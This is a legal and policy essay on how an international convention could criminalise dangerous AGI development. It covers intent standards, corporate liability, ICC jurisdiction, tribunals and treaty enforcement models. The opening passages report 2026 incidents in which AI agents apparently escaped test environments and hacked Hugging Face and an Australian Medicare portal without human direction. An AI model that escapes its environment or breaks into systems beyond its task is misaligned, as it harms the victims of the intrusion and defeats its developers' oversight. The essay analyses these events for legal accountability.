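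Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI intended either break-in. The company described the July attack as proof that AI agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It said its models "took actions we did not intend" in the Australian case, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If those accounts are right, a crime that required intent would not cover either break-in.

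Recklessness is harder to rule out. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", because the company chose to test, in a flawed environment, models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges, in the paraphrase of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had been getting out before the attack. The difference would affect the verdict in a criminal case, since a manager who saw the signs and ignored them may have been reckless, while one who missed them was at most negligent.

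OpenAI's security team had documented the June breach by 12 August, after a review of past tests, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the company had not noticed the breach earlier, it is not evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew when the July attack began. But OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and a prosecutor would quote that phrase to any executive who claimed to be surprised by a similar attack later.

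California's case is civil. It relies on the law of public nuisance and unfair competition, and Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. American officials and private parties had already taken several other steps:

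- Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had broken consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
- A coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness. In the statement from Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they describe the model as "released". CBS News reports that one of the two models was not available to the public, so an offence limited to releasing a dangerous system might have missed it.
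- Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless", as Kapko reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026). He was making a political criticism, and no court has found that the decisions met the legal standard.
- A private lawsuit claims that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the case has no merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

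None of these is a criminal prosecution. The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026).

Australia came closer to treating its incident as a crime. The government set up a taskforce to consider whether someone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. By November, the government seemed to be focusing on future incidents instead. OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the breach, which the prime minister called minor, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

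The Australian government's review suggested a new offence that would not require intent. When a model does something harmful, the company responsible for developing it would commit the offence if it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2010, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures. The Australian proposal is essentially a negligence standard for companies, so a sincere belief that the model was safe would not be enough, but a developer could defend itself by showing careful testing and monitoring. The offence is so far only an option for the government to "consider", so Head Topics' headline that Australia is imposing criminal penalties is premature.

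A duty to report would be simpler to enforce, and a drafter who wanted an early success could start with it. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency in charge of the portal on 10 September, 29 days after 12 August, the latest date by which its security team had documented the breach. The company therefore knew of the breach by August, whatever it knew in June. OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI developer, told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

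Neither sample offence would have covered the break-ins themselves. The threshold draft concerns the licence for the training run, and the endangerment draft requires a likelihood of mass death or injury. Existing cybercrime law fits better, but its intent requirement is a problem. In *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, Marotta and Madnick (2025) compared the UN's 2024 convention on cybercrime with more than 70 AI-related incidents and concluded that autonomous systems challenge traditional ideas of criminal intent. Their examples were mostly fraud, phishing and fake identities, which a human criminal usually does intend. The 2026 incidents support their point much better, because the convention's offence of illegal access applies to people who gain access intentionally, and apparently no person did.

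### Who would stand trial

Hundreds of people may work on a large training run. The engineer who starts it is the easiest to identify but may not know whether the company has a licence. A junior employee who prepares data has even less control. The threshold draft partly deals with this by including the word "knowing", but it should also require knowledge that there is no licence, so that an engineer can't be imprisoned for trusting the legal department.

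Executives make more important decisions than engineers, but they are harder to connect to the act. Under the Rome Statute, a civilian superior can be guilty of a subordinate's crime if they knew about it, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, and failed to act. But the subordinate must have committed a crime, so if every engineer lacked the necessary knowledge, the executive might escape liability too. Drafters could avoid this problem by requiring each company to name an officer who must approve large training runs and is personally responsible for the licence.

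Officials could also be prosecuted, for example a minister who ordered a secret AGI project. The Rome Statute exempts no one because of their official position, not even a head of state. But serving heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are immune from prosecution in other countries' national courts.

The company is in many ways the natural defendant, since it owns the chips, employs the engineers and receives the profits. Pearce noted that companies are likely to be the main subject of AGI rules, yet the ICC can try only human beings. During the negotiation of the Rome Statute, France proposed letting the court try companies, but delegates could not agree, partly because some countries' legal systems had no concept of corporate criminal liability.

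The African Union went further in 2014, when it adopted the Malabo Protocol. The protocol would give a planned African court jurisdiction over companies as well as people, for crimes that include corruption, money laundering and dumping hazardous waste. Under Article 46C, prosecutors could prove a company's intention by showing that the act was company policy, and they could infer the policy if it was the most reasonable explanation of what the company did. They could prove its knowledge by showing that the relevant information existed within the company, even if each employee held only part of it.

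Article 46C would be a great help in an AGI case. If one team at a developer knows that a model has escaped a test, and another knows that managers plan to run the model again without changes, neither team knows enough to be guilty alone, but the company may be guilty under the article. In the Medicare case, the rule would also have settled that OpenAI knew of the breach once its security team had recorded it, whether or not the chief executive had been told. However, no court has tried the rule, and the protocol is still far short of the fifteen ratifications it needs.

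The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the UN and Lebanon created to try people accused of killing former prime minister Rafic Hariri, also put companies on trial. In 2014 it charged the broadcaster Al Jadeed and one of its editors, Karma Khayat, with contempt of court over reports that allegedly endangered the secrecy of witnesses. Its contempt rules applied to "persons" and did not mention companies, and the judge hearing the case decided that he had no power to try the broadcaster. The appeals judges overruled him. In 2015 he acquitted the company because the prosecutor had not linked the offence to someone whose acts counted as the company's. He convicted Khayat on one charge, but she won her appeal. In a separate case in 2016, the tribunal convicted a newspaper company, Akhbar Beirut, and fined it €6,000.

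These cases show that an international court can try a company without much practical difficulty. But they are weak support for an AGI offence, because contempt concerns a court's power to protect its own proceedings. Al Jadeed also learned only after the broadcasts that "person" included a company. A treaty with heavy penalties should specify whether companies are covered instead of leaving judges to decide.

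Article 10 of the UN Convention against Transnational Organized Crime is the more likely model, since nearly every country has already accepted it. It requires each state party to make companies liable for the convention's offences but lets the state choose criminal, civil or administrative liability. The penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Punishing the company does not prevent the prosecution of the people who committed the offence. A country such as Germany, which fines companies through administrative law, can comply without making them criminally liable. The EU's AI Act also relies on fines, which for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

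Because of this flexibility, the same unlicensed training run could lead to a criminal conviction in one country and a regulatory fine in another. A wealthy company might treat the fine as a business expense, so a drafter would probably want to combine company liability with prison terms for the responsible officers.

An AI system cannot be a defendant under current law, because criminal courts try persons and no country is known to treat an AI system as one. A company is a legal person because legislation makes it one, and it has property that a court can take and directors who can answer for it. An AI system has no property to pay a fine, and deleting it would be closer to destroying a dangerous machine than to punishing an offender. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying a status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots, mainly to settle who pays for damage, but the EU did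 not adopt it.

A legislature could change this, but the change might mostly benefit developers, who could then blame the software. Bonta rejects the notion that "we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The law already treats a person who uses a small child or an animal to commit a theft as the thief. This works because the person meant the theft to happen. In the Hugging Face case, the models acted and apparently no person meant them to, so negligence and failure to prevent look more useful here than the older rules.

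### How much research to forbid

Even a well-written definition of a crime can fail if governments disagree about what should stay legal. This happened to a proposed UN convention on human cloning. France and Germany called for the convention in 2001, and The Washington Times (2005) recalled that the plan had broad international support. Almost everyone wanted to ban reproductive cloning, which means creating a cloned baby, but they disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make cloned embryos for medical research.

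The General Assembly set up a committee in December 2001 to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning, and by 2003 countries were divided over how much to ban. Costa Rica had drafted a treaty against all human cloning, and 45 countries, including the United States, sponsored a resolution supporting that approach. Belgium, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and ten others sponsored a resolution for a narrower ban. On 6 November 2003, Iran, on behalf of the Islamic states, moved to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. France, Germany, Belgium, China and Britain all voted to postpone, presumably because they preferred no treaty for now to one that also banned cloning for research.

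The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the same two drafts came back in 2004. The United Nations reported that Marc Pecsteen, the Belgian delegate, proposed a text that would ban reproductive cloning everywhere and leave each country free to forbid other kinds of cloning. This looks like a sensible compromise, but it did not satisfy governments that thought research on embryos took human lives, because a treaty that left the research legal would seem to tolerate it. In November the delegates gave up on a treaty and agreed to work on a declaration instead, using a text from Italy.

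In March 2005 the Assembly adopted the declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of life. Countries could read this as a ban on all cloning or only on some of it. That ambiguity was useful in a non-binding declaration but would make a criminal law unworkable. The British delegate blamed the other side's intransigence for the loss of the convention, according to UN News (2005).

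An AGI convention could divide governments in the same way cloning did. Reproductive and therapeutic cloning both start with a cloned embryo and differ in what the scientist does next. Similarly, the early stages of a large training run look much the same whether it might produce a medical research tool, a system for testing AI safety or something that nobody can control. Some governments will want to forbid the whole technique because they doubt that anyone can stop halfway, while others will want to forbid only the dangerous result. The AGI dispute may be more open to evidence than the cloning dispute, which was partly about the moral status of embryos, a question on which compromise is very hard. But far more money and military power depend on AI than ever depended on cloning.

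The ecocide lawyers finished in six months because they did not have to satisfy any governments. Their text was still only a proposal in 2024, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. A group of AI and criminal lawyers could probably write a decent AGI offence just as quickly. Adoption would be more likely if they kept the offence narrow, perhaps covering only large unlicensed training runs and deceiving inspectors, and left each state free to forbid more. Belgium's failure suggests that even this approach might not satisfy governments that want a complete ban.

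After the cloning vote, China said it had opposed the declaration because readers could take it to cover all forms of cloning. China would continue to oppose reproductive cloning and keep strict controls on therapeutic cloning, according to the United Nations. Other countries were also free to ban reproductive cloning under their own laws, but without a convention they had no shared definition of the crime and no treaty duty to try or extradite a scientist who had broken another country's ban.

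## Could an international court try the offence?

Oscar Pearce addressed this question most directly, in an article for Opinio Juris on what the designers of a treaty limiting AI development could learn from the International Criminal Court (ICC). He advised them to study how the court works, including where it works badly. He did not propose trying AI developers at the court, and he thought it unlikely that governments would agree to that.

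Pearce's first reason is that AI developers are mostly private. Writers on AI treaties tend to borrow from the nuclear and chemical inspection bodies, which deal mainly with governments. A limit on computing would have to bind companies and individual researchers, and he considered the ICC the leading international mechanism for enforcing obligations on anyone other than a state. This is a fair point, though the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers private chemists, by requiring each state party to punish their violations under its own law.

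He also thought drafters could copy the rule of complementarity, under which national courts go first, instead of inventing a new system of jurisdiction. He was interested in the court's cooperation rules, in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, because a company, its staff and its data centres may all be in different countries. Under Article 93, member states must locate people, question suspects, search premises, hand over records and freeze assets when the court asks. But a member may withhold evidence that relates to its national security, and many governments would claim this for the training records of their most capable models. If a member refuses without a valid reason, the judges cannot fine it, but they can report it to the other members, or to the UN Security Council if the Council referred the case. Non-members have no duty to help unless they have agreed to or the Security Council orders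 them to.

Pearce's last argument is that a company could exploit what he called the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole" by doing forbidden work in a country with weak rules and then selling the result in a country with strict ones. The strict country can inspect what happens on its own soil but cannot reasonably review the company's conduct everywhere else, so he wanted some form of international oversight. The problem is real, but a criminal court seems an odd remedy, because the company could keep selling the model even if an engineer went to prison. A shared register of violations, combined with a ban on selling the models listed in it, would deal with the profits more directly.

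He conceded that the ICC cannot try companies and handles graver crimes. He also warned that anyone designing an AI treaty would have to deal with the disputes over sovereignty, regional bias and legitimacy that the court has faced. Those disputes have become much worse since he wrote.

### The crimes on the list

Article 5 of the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) limits the court to the four core crimes, and the judges cannot add others.

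Building an AGI does not fit any of these four crimes. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and a developer who recklessly endangered everyone would not have that intent. A crime against humanity must form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, under the policy of a state or organisation, and the accused must know about the attack. A company's careless safety policy is not a policy of attacking civilians. War crimes require an armed conflict. Aggression requires a state to use armed force, and only people who control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it.

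Some uses of an AGI would already be crimes. A general who aims an AI-controlled weapon at civilians is as guilty as one who aims artillery at them. A leader who used an AGI to wreck another country's power grid might be guilty of aggression, because the definition includes a state's use of "any weapons" against another state's territory. Lawyers disagree, though, about when a cyberattack amounts to armed force. Under Article 25, a developer who supplied the system to help commit such a crime would be an accomplice. But all of these crimes require someone to misuse the system on purpose, and the convention's supporters worry at least as much about developers accidentally losing control of one.

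### Whom the court could reach

If the members added an AGI offence and all of them accepted it, Article 12 would let the court act when the conduct took place in a member state or the accused was a citizen of one. The members include Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea. The United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not members, and The Independent's *What to know about the International Criminal Court* (2025) notes that Russia and Israel are not either.

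The table applies Article 12 to an unlicensed training run:

| Who does it, and where | Could the court act? |
|---|---|
| An American in Texas | No |
| A Chinese citizen in Shanghai | No |
| A British citizen in Texas | Yes, because of nationality |
| An American in Norway | Yes, because of territory |
| Anyone, anywhere, after a Security Council referral | Yes |

Under the third row, a British engineer at an American laboratory could face a warrant while the American executive who gave the order did not. Companies could avoid the court's jurisdiction under the fourth row by keeping large training runs out of member states. The offence might then move AI development to the countries where the court has least power.

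Territory may be a broader basis than the table suggests. In 2018, ICC judges decided that the court could examine the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, which is not a member, to Bangladesh, which is. They held that only part of the crime had to happen on a member's territory. A prosecutor could make the same argument about a training run split between data centres in two countries, or about a system that escaped from Texas and copied itself onto servers in Germany. The argument would work only if the definition of the offence included what happened in the member state, so the drafters would need to cover operating a system as well as training it. That wording would also help with models trained before the Statute applied, since under Article 11 the court cannot try earlier conduct.

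Under Article 13, a case can start when a member state refers a situation to the prosecutor, when the prosecutor opens an investigation with the judges' permission, or when the Security Council refers a situation. Only the Council can give the court jurisdiction over a non-member's citizens for what they do at home, and the United States and China could each veto such a referral. Under Article 16, the Council can also suspend an investigation for twelve months at a time. This too requires a resolution, so a permanent member that can block a referral alone cannot halt a case without the support of other Council members.

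Complementarity, the rule that gives national investigations priority, can delay or block a case. When the prosecutor acts without a Council referral, any country that would normally have jurisdiction has a month to report that it is investigating the matter itself. The prosecutor must then defer to that country unless the judges decide otherwise. Non-members can use this rule, so the American government could delay a case about an American in Norway by opening its own investigation. If it investigated genuinely and decided not to prosecute, the ICC could not proceed. A country with no AGI offence in its law would have nothing to investigate, and the ICC's judges have treated cases as admissible when no state is acting. This would give governments that want to keep their citizens out of the ICC a reason to pass their own AGI laws.

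Under Article 17, the judges must also reject a case that is not grave enough. This is a problem for the threshold offence, because a defendant whose unlicensed model turned out to be harmless could argue that the case was too minor for an international court.

### Proof, orders and immunity

Article 30 requires intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided", so an amendment could set a lower standard for AGI. The Statute already sets a lower standard for military commanders, who can be guilty of crimes by forces under their control if they "should have known" about them. The standard for civilian superiors is higher, so a general running a secret AGI programme would be easier to convict than a chief executive running a similar one, unless the drafters changed the rule.

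Superior orders could also be a defence. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the defence applies if the person had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". An order to commit genocide is always manifestly unlawful, but an order to start a training run looks like ordinary work, so an engineer in a government laboratory who obeyed one might well be acquitted. That may be fair, but the prosecutor would then have to pursue the minister behind the order.

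In principle, Article 27 lets the court try the minister, but arresting the minister is harder. Article 98 bars the court from asking a country to break its duty to respect the immunity of another state's officials. The ICC's judges have held that this does not excuse members from arresting the leaders of non-member states, but some governments disagree or ignore the ruling. Tajikistan twice failed to arrest Vladimir Putin, whom the court wants for the deportation of Ukrainian children, and then gave notice that it was withdrawing from the court, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026).

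The Statute covers attempts, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for a forbidden training run to finish, provided the suspect had taken a substantial step towards it. Someone who voluntarily gave up the attempt would escape punishment, which suits an offence meant to stop people in time.

### How members add a crime

Any member may propose an amendment. The UN Secretary-General circulates the text, and after at least three months a majority of the members present and voting decides whether to take it up. If members cannot reach consensus, adoption requires two-thirds of all members, currently 84 of 125. Countries then ratify the amendment individually.

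Most amendments to the Statute bind every member once seven-eighths of them have ratified, but under Article 121(5), changes to the list of crimes bind only the members that accept them. If a member has not accepted a new crime, the court may not try that crime when the member's citizens commit it or when anyone commits it on the member's territory.

If Britain accepted an AGI amendment and France did not, the court could not try a French citizen for an unlicensed run in London, or a British citizen for one in Paris. Read literally, the clause protects members that refuse the amendment but not countries outside the court, so an American could face trial for an unlicensed run in London.

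The rule is meant to protect consent. A state that joined the court to punish genocide did not agree to punish whatever two-thirds of the members might later add, and without the rule its citizens could face prison for a crime its own parliament had rejected. For AGI, however, the rule means that a member with a leading AI company could stay in the court, vote in its assembly and reject the one amendment that affected that company.

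Members have changed the list before, but the crime of aggression shows how long it can take. The states that met in Rome in 1998 listed aggression but could not agree on a definition. Members adopted one in June 2010, but decided that the court could not use it until thirty of them had ratified it and the members had voted again after 1 January 2017. Jurisdiction began in July 2018, twenty years after the Rome meeting. Members could still opt out by declaration, and the court could not try aggression by a non-member's citizens or on its territory unless the Security Council referred the case, so it could not charge Russia's leaders with aggression against Ukraine. A 2023 Just Security article, quoted in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, said that changing these conditions was not possible "within a few months". Members held a special session on the conditions in July 2025 but did not agree to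 change them. The governments that host AI developers would probably demand the same exemptions for an AGI offence.

The biological weapons amendment was much less controversial. Members adopted it in December 2017, together with bans on blinding lasers and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. The amendment made it a war crime to use microbes or toxins as weapons, "whatever their origin or method of production", but it covers only use in armed conflict. A scientist who develops a biological weapon in peacetime commits no crime under it, even though nearly every government has renounced such weapons. An AGI offence would go further by criminalising the peacetime development of a technology that many governments want.

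The proposal to add ecocide is a closer parallel, because it too would punish peacetime conduct that is often legal and profitable. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally submitted it in September 2024, but members have not yet adopted it. No state has proposed an AGI amendment. Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site JusticeInfo that members could not vote before December 2027 even on the changes the United States is demanding. If Glenn is right that a self-improving AGI could arrive within two to five years of May 2026, it may well exist before the offence is added to the court's jurisdiction.

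### The court's record

By 2025 the court's judges had issued about 60 public arrest warrants. About 20 of those suspects had come into custody, about 30 were still free, and most of the others had died. By the end of that year, more than two decades after the court began work, nine people stood convicted of core crimes. The judges had also convicted a few people of interfering with witnesses.

The International Criminal Court is funded by its members, which it asked for €195 million for 2026, according to The Independent. *Five countries announce departure from International Criminal Court* (Walker, 2026) reported that the court had seven defendants in custody and 13 investigations when Chad gave notice of withdrawal in July 2026.

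The length of the court's past cases is a better guide to how an AGI trial might go than its budget per conviction, since much of the budget goes on investigations, victims and suspects still at large. Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader and the first person the court convicted, arrived in The Hague in March 2006 and heard the verdict six years later. Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army of Uganda, also waited about six years for his verdict. Ahmad al-Mahdi, who destroyed shrines in Timbuktu, pleaded guilty and was sentenced within about a year.

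A court that took six years to decide whether a model was an AGI would probably be ruling on a system that its owner had already retired, although the verdict might still matter to other developers. ChatGPT, the product that made large language models famous, was only four years old in November 2026. Offences with simpler facts, such as lying to an inspector, would presumably take less time to try.

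The court can try a former president when politics allows. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, opened on 30 November 2026 over killings in his "war on drugs". He denies any wrongdoing. The Philippines left the court in 2019, but the court keeps its jurisdiction over crimes committed before a country withdraws. Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025, after he had fallen out with his successor. A developer who relied on a friendly government might likewise be arrested after an election. A developer in the United States or China would have less to fear from a change of government, because neither country has ever joined the court.

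### Sanctions and withdrawals

The American government has stayed out of the court and has also imposed sanctions on it. President Trump signed an executive order in February 2025 that allowed sanctions on ICC officials, and by that December the government had sanctioned nine of them, including six judges and the chief prosecutor. In August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer (State Department, *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat*, 2026). On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said, "Either the ICC will end its threats, or we will end the ICC" (Lee, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*, 2026).

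The measures block the court's assets in the United States and restrict its dealings with Americans. According to Libnanews' *CPI* (2026), temporary licences allow some business to continue, and the main one covers members' contributions, staff salaries and other items until 7 April 2027. Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported that Washington meant this period to give members time to show progress on US complaints.

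The court has already changed how it operates because of US sanctions. It has replaced Microsoft products with open-source software and paid staff part of their 2026 salaries in advance, according to Infokava, which cites JusticeInfo. Japan, the largest contributor, paid its share early, and diplomats have discussed having the European Central Bank handle the court's money. An AGI prosecution would be especially vulnerable to the sanctions, because many of the relevant companies, cloud services and technical experts are American. An engineer in California who helped the prosecutor analyse a model might be breaking US law.

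The United States also wants the court to have power only over the citizens of member states, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). For an AGI offence, this would remove the fourth row of the table, so the court could not try an American or Chinese developer even for work done in Norway. Diplomats said there was no concrete plan to amend the Statute and that members were unlikely to accept blanket immunity for non-members' citizens. They were more open to clarifying the position of sitting heads of state and government from non-member countries.

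At a recent summit, according to Human Rights Watch, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", and expressed concern for state consent and the immunity of officials. Their governments hold three of the five vetoes on the Security Council. They seem unlikely to refer an AGI case to the court, or to let anyone else do so.

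Seven countries have decided to leave in the past year:

- Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali announced their departure together in September 2025 and gave formal notice in June 2026, so they remain bound until June 2027, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Parliamentarians urge Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali to stay* (2026). In the notice that the United Nations (2026) circulated, Burkina Faso called the court "selective and politicized".
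- Venezuela, which the court is investigating, announced its withdrawal on 25 July 2026 and accused it of geographical bias, according to Anews' *ICC concerned after Chad, Venezuela withdraw* (2026).
- Chad followed on 27 July. Its foreign minister said an American official had asked it four days earlier to reconsider its membership, according to an Associated Press report in Arab News.
- Nauru, which now calls itself Naoero, and Tajikistan came later in the year.

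Hungary announced in April 2025 that it would leave the International Criminal Court but cancelled its withdrawal just before it took effect. The court welcomed the reversal on 1 June 2026, according to The African Mirror's *Hungary reverses ICC exit, avoiding historic break with international court* (2026). Human Rights Watch cautions that American pressure does not explain every withdrawal.

Chad complained that nine of the court's 13 investigations were in Africa. The court's defenders correctly reply that several African governments referred those cases themselves, but the complaint has still damaged the court. An AGI offence would probably prompt a similar complaint. The court could prosecute people in Britain, France, Canada or Japan while larger American and Chinese projects continued, and those four governments would ask why they had agreed to expose their people to prosecution when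 the United States and China had not.

The court's members removed its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in July 2026 for serious misconduct, and they expect to elect a successor in December 2027. Sending AGI cases to the ICC now would add a new and technically difficult crime to the workload of a court that is struggling to pay its bills.

### A special tribunal

States could create a separate court for AGI offences. It could have jurisdiction over companies as well as people, judges with technical training, and secure facilities for examining a model without leaking it. Its founders could decide what state of mind the offence requires, and would not need 84 votes from the ICC's members. But the court would need a legal basis, and earlier courts have had three main kinds.

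The Security Council can impose a tribunal, and the strongest precedents are those for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994. The Yugoslavia tribunal charged 161 people and eventually accounted for all of them. However, it had help from NATO troops in Bosnia and from the European Union, which made cooperation a condition of membership. The United States and China face no similar pressure, and either could veto a tribunal.

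The UN can also set up a court by agreement with the country where the crimes took place. It did this with Cambodia and with Sierra Leone, whose special court convicted Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia. The Lebanon tribunal also began as an agreement, but the Security Council brought it into force after Lebanon's parliament failed to approve it. The tribunal convicted three men over the killing of Rafic Hariri, none of whom appeared in court. This model requires a willing host government, and a government that wanted to prosecute its own AI developers could do so in its own courts for much less money.

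The third basis is a treaty among willing states. In June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 countries, agreed to create a tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine because the ICC could not try it. That tribunal relies on Ukraine's right to punish crimes on its territory. An AGI tribunal could work the same way, with, for example, Britain, France, Canada and Japan pooling the powers their national courts already have. But the Ukraine tribunal cannot try Russia's president, prime minister or foreign minister while they remain in office, because a treaty among some states does not remove the immunity of another state's leaders.

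Tribunals vary widely in cost. The Yugoslavia tribunal spent more than $300 million in 2008 and 2009 combined, at the height of its work. Cambodia's court cost a similar amount over sixteen years and convicted three people. An AGI tribunal might be cheaper because it would not have to exhume graves or find witnesses in war zones, though it would need well-paid experts and a lot of computing power. Since it might also sit idle for years, its founders could keep a list of judges to call when a case arose instead of paying a permanent staff.

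All the tribunals described here dealt with events that had already happened, in a known place, and mostly with acts that were already crimes. An AGI tribunal would have to exist before the offence to deter anyone or act in time. Governments find it easier to pay for a court after a massacre than to pay for one to guard against a danger that some of them doubt. If only willing states joined, the tribunal could try few cases that their national courts could not. Its main advantages would be common rules, the power to try companies, and some independence from governments that own or depend on the developers.

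## Could national courts enforce the convention instead?

National courts, rather than an international court, could try the AGI offence if the convention made it a transnational crime. States would have to extradite or prosecute suspects, and would also promise to help one another with evidence and arrests.

### The hijacking model

In the late 1960s, hijackers could often escape trial by landing in a country that had no law against the crime or did not want to send them back. In September 1968, the assembly of the UN's aviation agency asked for a study of the problem, and a conference in The Hague adopted a convention on 16 December 1970. It came into force the following October, thirty days after the tenth ratification. In the preamble, reproduced in LexisNexis China's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (1970), the states cited "an urgent need to provide appropriate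 measures for punishment of offenders".

| Step | Hague Convention of 1970 | What an AGI convention would need |
|---|---|---|
| Define the crime | Article 1: seizing an aircraft in flight by force or threat | A clear act, such as a large training run without a licence |
| Punish it | Article 2: "severe penalties" | A prison term long enough to allow extradition |
| Claim jurisdiction | Article 4: the state where the aircraft is registered, the state where it lands with the suspect on board, and any state that finds the suspect and does not extradite | The state where the data centre is, the developer's home state, and any state that finds the suspect and does not extradite |
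| Detain the suspect | Article 6: custody, a preliminary enquiry and notice to the other states concerned | The same |
| Extradite or prosecute | Article 7 | The same |
| Help other states | Articles 8 and 10: extradition and legal assistance | The same, with access to training records |

The model depends on Article 7, which requires a country that finds a suspect and does not extradite them to submit the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever", according to the text reproduced by Derechos. The prosecutors decide as they would for any other serious crime under their own law. They can drop a case if the evidence is weak, so Article 7 does not guarantee a trial or a conviction.

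Each country must also write the crime into its own law. Ireland did this in 1973 with an Act that includes the convention's text as a schedule (achtanna.ie).

The Hague Convention does not apply to domestic cases, according to LegaCarta's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft*. That limit made sense for hijacking because a country can deal with a purely internal flight by itself. An AGI convention that copied it would exclude the most likely offence, which is a company training a model in its own country with its own staff.

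Governments have used the same model for hostage-taking, torture, terrorist bombings, drug trafficking and organised crime. The UN's 1988 drug treaty also requires states parties to punish people who supply listed chemicals or equipment knowing that someone will use them to make illegal drugs. An AGI convention could treat advanced chips the same way. But proving that knowledge would be harder, because most buyers of advanced chips have a legal use for them and a seller could plausibly claim not to have known that a particular buyer didn't.

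Another state can sue a state that ignores its duty to extradite or prosecute. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom survivors accused of torture, had lived in Senegal since 1990. Belgium sued Senegal in the International Court of Justice under the torture convention, and in 2012 the judges ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Dakar convicted him in 2016. The duty worked, but the conviction came 26 years after he arrived, and by then Senegal's government had become willing to have him tried.

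### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The newest treaty of this kind, the UN convention on cybercrime, is also the closest to AI. Russia had promoted such a treaty for at least a decade before negotiations began, according to Just Security's *Cybercrime is Dangerous, But a New UN Treaty Could Be Worse*. The 2019 General Assembly resolution that started the drafting had 79 votes in favour, while 93 states voted against it or abstained. The Assembly adopted the finished text in December 2024, and states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Global Issues' *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025).

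Signatures have come quickly. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 78 by mid-July 2026, and a later update brought the total to 95 by 25 September, counting the European Union as well as its members. The 17 additions include Canada, India and Norway. China, Russia and Britain have signed. The United States declined to sign in Hanoi, according to The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries*, and says it is still reviewing the treaty.

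Ratifications have come much more slowly. The treaty needs forty to enter into force, and the database lists three: Qatar in February 2026, then Azerbaijan and Viet Nam in April. La Prensa's *Convención de las NN.UU contra el Ciberdelito* gives the same totals. The convention does not bind anyone yet. An older treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, already serves many of the same purposes. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The United States is a party, but Russia and China are not.

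Articles 7 to 17 of the new *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) list its offences, all of which require intent. They include breaking into computers, intercepting data, damaging data or systems, supplying hacking tools, online fraud, child sexual abuse material, sharing intimate images without consent, and laundering the proceeds.

The convention's duty to extradite or prosecute is weaker than the one from 1970. It applies only when a country refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its citizen and the country seeking the suspect asks for a prosecution. A country that refuses for another reason, such as a suspicion that the charge is political, does not have to put the case to its prosecutors. The older wording would be better for an AGI convention, since there would almost certainly be arguments about political motives.

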